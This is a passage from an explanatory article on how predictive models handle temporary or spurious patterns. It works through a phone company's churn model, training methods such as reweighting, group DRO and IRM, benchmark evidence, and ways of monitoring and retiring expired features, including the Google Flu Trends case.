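| Look for features that work the same way in every environment | Records from periods or places where the pattern differs |

### Dropping or replacing the contract code

Dropping the code takes minutes, but the company also has to drop the start date, discount and tariff, because they identify nearly the same customers. A model that uses only the complaints column does much worse in the training period but better a year later, with an AUC of 0.663 compared with 0.636 for the model that also uses the code.

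If all the contract columns are dropped, the model also can't use the effect of an exit fee ending. Keeping the column for months left in the minimum term would preserve that information. In the training period, 13,000 customers had terms that ended within 60 days, of whom 10,000 had the code and 3,000 were on ordinary contracts.

The replacement will work in later periods only if customers are also more likely to leave when ordinary contracts end. Suppose that 5,000 customers reach the end of ordinary contracts a year later. The first column of figures below assumes that 25% of them leave, the rate used so far for such customers. The second assumes that they leave no more often than other customers, with the same total number of leavers in each period.

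| | 25% leave when an ordinary contract ends | 5% leave when an ordinary contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training period, leavers among customers whose term is ending | 4,750 of 13,000 (37%) | 4,150 of 13,000 (32%) |
| Training period, AUC of the new column alone | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| A year later, leavers among customers whose term is ending | 1,250 of 5,000 (25%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| A year later, AUC of the new column alone | 0.61 | 0.50 |

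During the training period, the new column looks about equally good in both cases, because most of the customers it picks out have the code. A year later, it is useful in one case and worthless in the other. The company can tell the cases apart in advance only by looking at the 3,000 ordinary contracts separately.

Even in the good case, a model trained without the code would predict that 37% of customers leave when their term ends. That is about 1,830 of the 5,000, when 1,250 actually leave. The company can avoid this by keeping the code during training and blanking it for every customer when the model is in use. The model can then learn a rate of 40% for expiring contracts with the code and 25% for those without it, and it will apply the 25% to everyone whose term is ending. Leaving the 10,000 coded customers out of the training data would give the same rate, but the model would lose the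 information they provide about complaints.

### Weighting the training records

A team can also keep all its records and change how much each one counts:

weighted loss = (1/n) × [weight₁ × loss₁ + … + weightₙ × lossₙ]

The aim is to choose weights that make the pattern disappear. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the strength of a pattern with the ratio P(feature | outcome) / P(feature), which is 1 when the two are unrelated. Among the phone company's leavers, 47% have the code, compared with 10% of all customers, so the ratio is 4.7. If the company divides 1 by the ratio for each combination of code and outcome, it gets the weights it needs:

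| | Customers | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the code, left | 4,000 | 0.21 | 850 |
| With the code, stayed | 6,000 | 1.53 | 9,150 |
| Without the code, left | 4,500 | 1.70 | 7,650 |
| Without the code, stayed | 85,500 | 0.96 | 82,350 |

In the weighted data, 8.5% of customers leave whether or not they have the code, so the code alone no longer lowers the loss.

However, these weights remove too much. Every coded customer was also at the end of a minimum term, so the weights also weaken the relation between reaching the end of a term and leaving. The weighted leaving rate is 15.8% for customers whose term was ending and 7.4% for the rest, a gap of about 8 points instead of the 21 seen with ordinary contracts. It would be better to weight the coded customers so that their leaving rate is 25%, the same as for other customers whose terms were ending. This requires a weight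 of 0.625 for coded leavers, 1.25 for coded stayers and 1 for everyone else.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network may have learned a durable feature but given it too little weight. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a way to correct this without retraining the whole network:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction.
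3. Collect a small set of records in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the outcome.
4. Fit a new last layer to those records.

The phone company could train the model on 1,000 customers from each of the four rows in the table above. Half of these 4,000 customers left, so the company would have to scale the predicted risks down afterwards, but the scaling wouldn't change the order in which staff call people.

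Retraining the last layer can only work with features the network has already learned. Two tests on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, suggest how much this matters. In the training pictures, 95% of water birds appear against water and 95% of land birds against land. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found no benefit: worst-group accuracy was 31.6% with retraining and 32.2% without it. Neither test gave the method labels for the backgrounds. But Gourabathina's team started with networks already trained on a large general collection of photographs, while Li's team trained theirs from scratch, which probably explains much of the difference.

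### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model f that minimises max over groups g of [average loss of f in group g]

Training alternates between two steps. The program first measures each group's loss and raises the weight of the groups with the highest losses. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. The weights change as the model improves, rather than staying fixed.

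With the same four groups and the contract code as the only input, a model trained to minimize average loss predicts a 40% risk for customers with the code and 5% for the rest. Its worst-off group is the leavers without the code, whose logistic loss is −ln(0.05), or 3.00. A model trained with group DRO predicts 50% for everyone, because any other prediction would raise the loss for either leavers or stayers. This lowers the worst group's loss to 0.69 but raises the average loss from 0.25 to 0.69.

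That model is useless by itself. But with more columns, it could lower the worst group's loss below 0.69 only by using information that separates leavers from stayers both among people with the code and among people without it. Complaints do this to some extent.

To use group DRO, the team has to name the groups in advance. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, however a population divides into groups, at least one group is risky to omit. If the team omits it, either average-loss training already solves the group DRO problem, or group DRO can return a model that does worse on the omitted group than average-loss training would. A phone company that grouped its customers by region and outcome, but not by contract code, could face this risk.

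### The same best predictor in every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside their coloured-digit experiment, uses environments instead of groups. It splits the model into two parts. One part, Φ, turns the input into features, and the other, w, turns those features into a prediction:

choose Φ and w to minimise the total loss over all environments, on condition that w is the best predictor for Φ in each environment separately

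That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty:

total over environments e of [lossₑ + λ × (slope of lossₑ with respect to w)²]

If the slope is zero in an environment, no small change to w would improve the predictions there. When λ is large, the program brings the slopes close to zero in every environment, even if this lowers accuracy.

Suppose the phone company uses its training period and the following year as two environments. The best prediction for a customer with the code is 40% in one and 3% in the other. If Φ includes the code, no single w can be best in both environments, so IRM favors a Φ that leaves it out.

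Complaints don't quite pass the test either. Customers who complained leave at a rate of 20% in both periods, but the rate for those who didn't complain falls from 7.2% to 3.2%. More than half of the customers who left without complaining in the training period had the code. A durable feature can therefore look unstable because the model leaves something out, and anyone using IRM may have to accept features that are only roughly stable.

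### Why the training records must show the pattern changing

Suppose the company has data only from spring and autumn 2024, before the coded contracts ended. In both periods, 1% of customers with the code leave within 60 days, compared with 5% of other customers. The relation is the same in both environments, so IRM would keep the code as a reliable sign that a customer will stay.

No other algorithm could do better from these records alone. The share of coded customers who leave when their contracts end could turn out to be 40% or 5%, and the 2024 records would be identical either way. Any given training method would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and that model would be wrong in at least one of them.

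Reweighting, last-layer retraining and group DRO can work with records from a single period, but they need counterexamples. The company's 2025 data has some, because 6,000 coded customers stayed. A lender's data from the student loan pause has none, because it includes no paused borrowers with missed payments to give more weight to.

These methods also need a person to identify the suspect feature. Nothing in the 2025 data shows that the contract code is a temporary predictor and complaints are a lasting one. That information has to come from the register, an older batch of contracts that has already expired, or a region where the company never made the offer.

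### Tests against well-tuned average-loss training

Specialised training methods have often done no better than average-loss training in careful comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared average-loss training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, including coloured digits, rotated digits, wild animals, and objects shown in photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, the researchers held back one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

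They also compared three ways of choosing the settings: by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, by accuracy on a training environment left out in turn, and by accuracy on data from the test environment itself. The last of these isn't available in practice. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets:

| Data used to choose the settings | Average-loss training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of all nine methods |
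|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| One training environment left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat average-loss training by more than one point. Average-loss training also did better than specialised methods had in earlier published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to larger networks, careful tuning and training on altered copies of the images.

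On the coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% and average-loss training 58.5% when the researchers chose the settings with data from the test environment, a large difference that isn't visible in the averages. When they chose the settings with data from the training environments, both scored about 52%. A version of IRM that ignores colour does worse on data where colour is still predictive, so a team that chooses its settings on such data will tend to reject that version. The phone company would make the same mistake if it tuned IRM on shuffled rows.

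#### Replies about the choice of datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all the datasets except the coloured digits, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. A method designed for changes in that relation would have little to correct. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) tested this explanation with several versions of the coloured digits. IRM kept its advantage in the versions where a hidden common cause, or an effect of the label, produced the misleading correlation, but had no advantage in the version where only the mix of inputs changed.

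Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that the spurious correlation does not change harmfully in these sets. They recommend building tests around natural interventions such as a pandemic. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, the paper behind the MIT work on failing subgroups, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that averaging over varied test cases can produce the same misleading result.

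Even on harder tests, the specialised methods have had limited success. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted correlations in medical data and reversed them in the test. The methods beat average-loss training by a significant margin only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation. A team that knows its data contains a temporary pattern has good reason to try these methods, but should compare them with a well-tuned ordinary model on data where the pattern has changed.

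### Keeping only causal features

Another common suggestion is to keep only features that cause the outcome, on the theory that they will still predict it when other relations change. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained and tested the models in different settings, which in the diabetes task were different racial groups.

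They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they classed education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because having diabetes can also change them, and high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes. The causal sets were often very small, containing 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

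The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in both the old and the new settings in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models with only causal features often did little better than predicting the most common outcome. Their accuracy also fell at least as much in new settings as that of models with all the features. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that allowed this test. IRM and similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough data to run them.

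Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check these results. When they moved single features between the sets, or tried 500 random sets of features per task, they found only one clear exception. In a task to predict whether students would answer a question correctly, removing the column for the skill tested made the model more accurate in new settings, even though that skill is plainly a cause.

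Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, also found that models did better with more than the causal features. Slides on the work by Reddy and colleagues give these accuracies in new settings, using Nastl and Hardt's division of features:

| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, average-loss training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
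| Neural network, group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Neural network, IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features makes little difference and slightly lowers accuracy for two of the four methods. The strict causal sets seem to do badly largely because they leave out so much.

#### When a non-causal feature is worth keeping

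In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues reply that the tests didn't meet the conditions of the causal theory. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, many features in the causal sets, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations with the outcome, while many non-causal features had relations that barely changed. Nastl and Hardt had also concluded that real tabular datasets rarely meet the theory's assumptions, so the two groups disagree more about interpretation than about the facts.

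To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from this equation:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed numbers. In training, s is 1. A model with all the features did better than the causal model when s was still 1 in the test, but worse when s was −1.

The same equation gives the point at which the advantage changes hands. Let V be the variance of b · r, and assume that x and r are unrelated and average zero. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors are:

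all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V

causal feature only: 1 + s²V

The model with all the features is better when s is above 0.5, meaning the non-causal relation has kept more than half its strength. As a rough guide, the gap in leaving rates linked to the phone company's code goes from 35 points to −2, so s is about −0.06 and the company should drop that column. The gap for the end of the minimum term goes from 32 points to 21, so s is about 0.66 and that column is worth keeping.

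A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still improve predictions if one of the actual causes is missing from the data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome has two causes of equal strength, and only one is in the data. A third column has no effect on the outcome but partly reflects the missing cause. Adding that column lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5 while its relation to the missing cause is stable. If the column later picks up extra random noise with variance v, the error of a model trained on the original data rises to 1.5 + v/4, so the model would predict better without the column once v exceeds 2.

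Their method uses the inputs in each new setting, such as whether the column's variance has jumped, to determine whether the model should use such a column there. It works without outcomes from the new setting, but the training data must include environments in which the relation broke down. It improved predictions in two applications, though only slightly in one that used census data on income. Like adversarial validation, it would probably miss the phone company's problem, because the share of customers with the code changes so little.

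The company could train one model with the doubtful feature and one without it on the old data, then use a few outcomes from the new period to choose between them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear regression that the number of outcomes needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new period. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number needed. Simply picking the model with the lower measured error can require a number proportional to 1/Δ², which would quadruple in the same case. A reversal is the easiest change to detect because it makes the difference large. For example, the old model would predict that 40 of 100 coded customers will leave, when only about 3 would.

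### Newer training methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without needing labels for the spurious feature. Almost all the evidence for them comes from comparing groups or places rather than earlier and later records.

#### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A *generative classifier* learns P(x | y), how likely the input would be under each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

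P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y)

To learn P(x | y), the model has to account for the whole input, so it can't stop learning once a shortcut predicts the label. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from image generators and language models, and compared them with ordinary ones on five datasets. The figures are accuracy on the worst group or, for the tissue samples, at a new hospital:

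| Dataset | Average-loss training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue samples | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The gains can come with lower accuracy on data like the training data, which fell from 90.6% to 79.8% for the toxic comments. Classification is also slow because the model has to evaluate every possible label for each input, and the researchers say this takes an impractical amount of computation for the image models.

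Only the satellite images involve a change over time. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the test images date from several years after the training images, but the test doesn't reverse the correlations found in training. The generative classifier also scored higher on images from the training period, by 62.8% to 51.1%, and its later results were about what you would expect from that lead. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether the method resists temporary patterns.

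In simulations by Li and colleagues, the generative approach favoured the features that agreed most consistently with the label. This helps when the core feature is the more consistent one. In the phone company's training period, leavers are 7.2 times as likely as stayers to have the contract code but only 2.7 times as likely to have complained, so a generative classifier would probably rely on the code.

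#### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each step in gradient descent, and changing it requires only another training run. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on spurious features. These networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed parts of them.

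The tests covered artificial data, altered images of digits and objects, Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and three standard image collections. None compared earlier with later records. In most of the artificial and altered datasets, 10% of the training cases contradicted the shortcut, and in two, 2.5% did. Large steps seem to work partly by making the network confidently wrong about these exceptions, which then have a greater effect on its weights.

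The researchers concentrated on problems where the core feature predicts every training label and the shortcut doesn't. The contract code is a different kind of shortcut, because during the training period it predicts leaving better than any durable column does. A larger learning rate is worth trying, but there is no evidence that it would help in this case.

#### Selecting the training data

Teams often train on a small part of a large dataset to save computing time. Favouring cases that contradict the shortcut when selecting that part might also make the model more robust. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on ten image and text datasets with known spurious correlations, using five ways of scoring cases and five rules for selecting them. None of the ten datasets tested change over time.

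Some scores helped to find the exceptions. In one dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, a score based on how often a network learned and then forgot each picture had an average precision of 13.8%, compared with 5.0% for random selection. A score based on distance from the centre of each class reached only 5.2%. But training on selections with weaker spurious correlations didn't reliably make models more robust. With very small selections, a model could also score well on average while doing badly on the worst group.

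#### Correcting a model where it makes mistakes

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method called MARLA, which adds a small correction to a finished neural network:

1. Train the network on 80% of the training data and set the other 20% aside.
2. For each case set aside, find p, the probability the network gave to the right answer, and weight the case in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)).
3. Find the few directions in the network's internal features along which the weighted cases vary most.
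4. Learn a correction to the network's output that uses only those directions.

The number γ controls how much the mistakes count. If γ is 3, a case with p = 0.05 counts about 13 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Limiting the correction to a few directions keeps it from disturbing the rest of the model.

Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive care records, and from 41.7% to 75.3% on chest X-rays, although average accuracy on the X-rays fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Some rival methods made worst-group accuracy much worse. One that retrains on extra copies of misclassified cases lowered it from 93.3% to 67.2% on records of heart patients.

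The researchers mention COVID-19 as an example of why the important groups may change, since new variants, vaccination and treatments altered which patients a model needed to handle well. But they tested accuracy across groups such as age, sex and race, and they don't present any of these tests as a test of change over time. They also say the method assumes that the relevant failures already occur in the data that was set aside. At the phone company, that data would come from the months when the contracts ended, so it would include no coded customers from the following year.

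## Using a temporary pattern knowingly and noticing when it ends

Keeping a temporary pattern may be better than removing it if the pattern improves predictions for another year and the team can stop using it soon after it ends.

Suppose the phone company's rival starts a new campaign in which it pays the exit fees of customers in certain districts who switch. While the campaign lasts, a customer's district helps predict whether they will leave mid-contract. Nobody at the phone company knows when the campaign will end.

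### A break-even rule

Whether to use the district depends on four numbers:

- g, the monthly gain from using the pattern while it lasts, compared with a model that ignores it
- h, the chance each month that the pattern ends
- L, the monthly loss from using the pattern after it has ended
- d, the number of months before anyone notices and stops using it

If h is the same every month, the pattern lasts 1/h months on average, so the expected gain is g/h. The expected loss is L × d. Using the pattern pays if:

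g / h > L × d

Suppose better-aimed calls are worth $20,000 a month during the campaign, and afterwards the company wastes $50,000 a month on calls and discounts for the wrong people until it notices the campaign has ended. If h is 0.1, the campaign lasts ten months on average, so the calls bring in an average of $200,000. The company then breaks even if it takes four months to notice the end. It comes out $50,000 ahead if it takes three months and $50,000 behind if it takes five.

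The rule is based only on the average outcome. With a three-month delay, the campaign has to last at least eight months for the gains to cover the loss, and there is a 52% chance that it ends sooner. The average is positive because a few campaigns run for a long time. A company that can't afford to lose $130,000, the loss if the campaign ended after one month, might reasonably decline.

The value of h is also a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. With a three-month delay, the pattern is no longer worth using once h exceeds about 0.13. h can also change over time. For a contract with a fixed end date, it is close to zero until that date and then 1, so the company can use the pattern until then and drop it without having to guess when it will end. The rule also assumes that a pattern stops abruptly, although many fade, and that using it doesn't make it end sooner.

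Finally, it counts only the company's money. If L stands for sepsis patients whom a hospital fails to treat in time, weighing those patients against months of slightly better alerts is a poor way to decide.

Under this rule, noticing one month sooner that a pattern has ended saves $50,000. Patterns last ten months on average, so monitoring that achieves this is worth up to about $5,000 a month.

### Watching inputs, predictions and outcomes

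The company can see changes in its inputs first, because they need no outcomes. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The team divides a column's values into bins, finds the share of customers in each bin in the training data and in the new data, and adds up over the bins:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The PSI is 0 when the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

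For the contract code there are two bins. The share of customers with the code falls from 10% to 6%, and the share without it rises from 90% to 94%:

PSI = (−0.04 × ln 0.6) + (0.04 × ln 1.044) = 0.020 + 0.002 = 0.022

With 100,000 customers, a fall of four percentage points is far too large to be chance, yet the PSI stays well under 0.1. If the team cut the old monthly bills into five bins of 20% each and the new price list changed the shares to 5%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%, the PSI for the monthly bill would be 0.32. Like adversarial validation, PSI would therefore flag the harmless monthly bill and miss the dangerous column.

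The model's predictions can also be checked immediately. The model that uses the code and complaints predicted that 8.5% of customers would leave in the training period. A year later, its average prediction is 7.1%. This looks like a slight improvement, and the PSI of the predictions is again only 0.02. A fixed model's predictions can change only if its inputs do, so this check mostly shows which input changes affect the predictions. It can't detect that only 4.9% of customers are actually about to leave.

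Outcomes reveal it, provided the team looks at the right group. Take 100 customers with the code. If the old 40% rate still held, about 40 of them should leave within 60 days, with a standard deviation of:

√(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 4.9

Only 3 leaving is more than seven standard deviations below what the model predicts. The chance of 3 or fewer is about three in a billion billion, so the company can drop the code without collecting more evidence.

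Staff call the customers the model flags and offer them a better deal, so if 3 of 100 leave after a call, the pattern may have ended or the calls may have worked very well. To find out which, the company needs to choose these 100 customers at random from those the model flags and not call them. While the pattern holds, the company will lose some customers it could have kept, and the monitoring budget should include the cost of losing them.

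The other difficulty is the 60-day wait, which partial results can shorten. If departures are spread evenly over the period, 10 of the 100 should have left by day 15 under the old rate. If the true rate is now 3%, the company will probably see at most one departure by then, and the chance of so few under the old rate is about 0.03%. Detecting the change would take much longer if the outcome were rarer or the gap between the two rates were smaller.

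### When the quick labels are a biased sample

Card fraud teams get some labels quickly and others much later. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the routine at the payments company they worked with. Each day a model ranks the payments, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the few most suspicious ones, which is all they can check. Those payments get a label almost at once. The rest get one only when a customer disputes the payment, or when enough time has passed, perhaps a month, for the company to assume it was genuine.

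The quick labels are recent but unrepresentative, since they cover only cards that the model had already flagged. The slow labels cover all cards but may be out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each kind and averaged the two scores. They tested this on more than 75 million online payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, with investigators checking 100 cards a day.

To imitate a sudden change, they joined payments from two non-consecutive months, and did this ten times. After the join, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for a model that used only the slow labels. But the quick labels could not replace the slow ones, since a model trained on them alone was by far the worst at ranking all payments. A standard correction for unrepresentative samples made that model even worse at picking out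 fraud, apparently because the correction gave least weight to the riskiest payments.

When a temporary pattern ends, a model's false alarms are noticed sooner than the cases it misses. A phone company model that expects coded customers to leave will produce false alarms once the pattern ends, and staff will find out quickly because they call those customers. A model trained on the 2024 data would wrongly rate the same customers as safe, so nobody would call them, and the company would discover the mistake only after thousands had left. Checking a small random sample of low-risk cases each month guards against this.

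### Google Flu Trends

Learning soon afterwards whether a prediction was right is of no use if nobody acts on it. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the frequency of 45 search terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published the official figure about a week later.

Google chose the search terms for Google Flu Trends from some 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past data points. With that many candidates, some will match by accident and others because they also rise in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which Google had to remove. The system then failed to detect the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google recalibrated it.

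From August 2011, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that they also put that season's peak three weeks late.

One likely cause is that Google had changed its search page. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase flu searches even if flu cases had not risen. If so, the link between searches and illness was a temporary pattern that depended on the design of the page. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 terms, and alarming news coverage probably added to the errors in 2012–13.

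The delay is easier to establish. Nearly complete CDC figures were available within two or three weeks, but Google didn't revise the model again until August 2013. In the break-even rule, d was about two years, and hardly any of that was spent waiting for outcomes. A weekly chart of the estimate minus the official figure would have shown the problem within months.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that the system's reputation is worse than it deserves. Critics had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which officials didn't have at the time. Kandula and Shaman instead compared its errors with those of the CDC's first, incomplete figures. Excluding the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times the CDC's. In 2012–13 it was 33 times the CDC's, so the criticism of Google's estimates for that season stands.

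They also trained a second model each week on past data to correct Google's newest estimate, using Google's estimates and the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model of past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model trained on. So the searches still contained useful information, and regular recalibration could have recovered much of it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

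### Expiry dates, fallbacks and retraining

A team that wants a short delay has to decide beforehand what it will do when a pattern ends. There are four common arrangements:

| Response | What starts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for a column | A date in the column register | The pattern may end early, or the date may move |
| Fallback model without the column | An expiry date or an alert | Somebody has to keep a second model tested and ready |
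| Scheduled retraining | The calendar | A pattern that ends just after one retraining does harm until the next |
| Retraining on an alert | A monitor | There are few labelled records from the new conditions |

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, after which the software stops using the column whether or not anyone remembers why. The column's owner should confirm the date a month or two ahead, since rules change, and HARP's end date moved seven times. The rival's campaign has no known end date, so the company would have to rely on monitoring.

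A fallback model shortens the delay most. Suppose outcomes take two months to arrive, and training, testing and approving a new model takes another three. The total delay is five months, and by the break-even rule the company shouldn't use the district at all. If a tested model that doesn't use the district is ready to take over on the day of the alert, the delay is two months, and the expected result changes from a loss of $50,000 to a gain of $100,000. The fallback needn't perform as well as the main model does while the pattern lasts.

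After an alert, it is better to switch to the fallback at once and retrain when enough new outcomes have arrived. Retraining immediately is of limited use because nearly all the labelled records still come from before the change.

#### How often to retrain

Recent studies suggest that many teams retrain more often than they need to. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Retraining less often used less computing time and kept the forecasts about as accurate.

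That is good evidence about ordinary drift in retail sales but weaker evidence about temporary patterns, because an average over thousands of products could hide a few whose promotions had just ended.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put a cost on each side of the decision:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

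Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method forecasts how accurate the old model and a retrained one would be in future periods, allows for uncertainty in those forecasts, and retrains if that seems cheaper. They compared it with programs that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data. These are results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

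| | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a detected change (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Retrain on forecast costs | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule, with hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The change detector ignores the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often in both cases, which was too often when the cost was high and not often enough when it was low. Regol and colleagues' method had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets, though on some of them by a very small margin.

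The method learns from how quickly earlier models lost accuracy, so it should suit gradual change best. A batch of contracts that all end in the same month may have no precedent in that history, so the company would still need its events calendar.

#### How much history to train on

A short training window forgets an expired pattern sooner. Suppose that the leaving rate among customers with some code drops overnight from 40% to 3%, and that each month supplies the same number of them. A model retrained on a moving window would learn these rates:

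| Months of outcomes since the change | 3-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| 12 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A model trained on the short window recovers nine months earlier, but the window is also much more likely to fall entirely within some other temporary condition. The phone company's winter promotion ran from November to April. A model trained on November to January would have no examples of customers from outside the promotion, so it could not separate the promotion's effects from lasting ones. A 12-month window ending in January would include nine months without the promotion.

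A short window also leaves fewer records of small groups and can't show a yearly cycle. Long histories have their own problems, but shortening them doesn't prepare a model for unprecedented events. The investment manager Michael Heldmann recalls in *Model misfires raise questions over training data*, an article on the finance site Risk.net, that models trained on long histories failed "pretty spectacularly" in 2020. A model trained only on 2019 would have had no pandemic in its data either.

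When the register shows which column has expired, the company can avoid much of this trade-off by dropping that column and its proxies while still training on the longer history.

### Stock-market patterns that weakened after publication

In financial markets, people can end a pattern by using it. If a share reliably rose every Friday, traders would buy it on Thursday, which would raise Thursday's price until there was nothing left to gain on Friday. Such a pattern lasts only while too few people know about it or can afford to trade on it.

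McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how 97 published predictors of share returns fared over time. The predictors came from 80 studies and included measures such as a company's size and its recent share performance. For most of them, McLean and Pontiff imagined an investor who buys the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bets against the worst fifth. The average returns were:

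| Period | Average return a month |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

These averages fall by 31% at first and by 55% in total. The paper's headline figures of 26% and 58% come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns.

Some of the drop before publication is presumably overfitting, since researchers are more likely to publish a predictor that did well in their sample by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some traders will have heard of the research early. They attribute at least the other 32 points to investors who learned from the publications. In support, they found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that returns fell less where the shares were costly or risky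 to trade.

#### Replications and disputes

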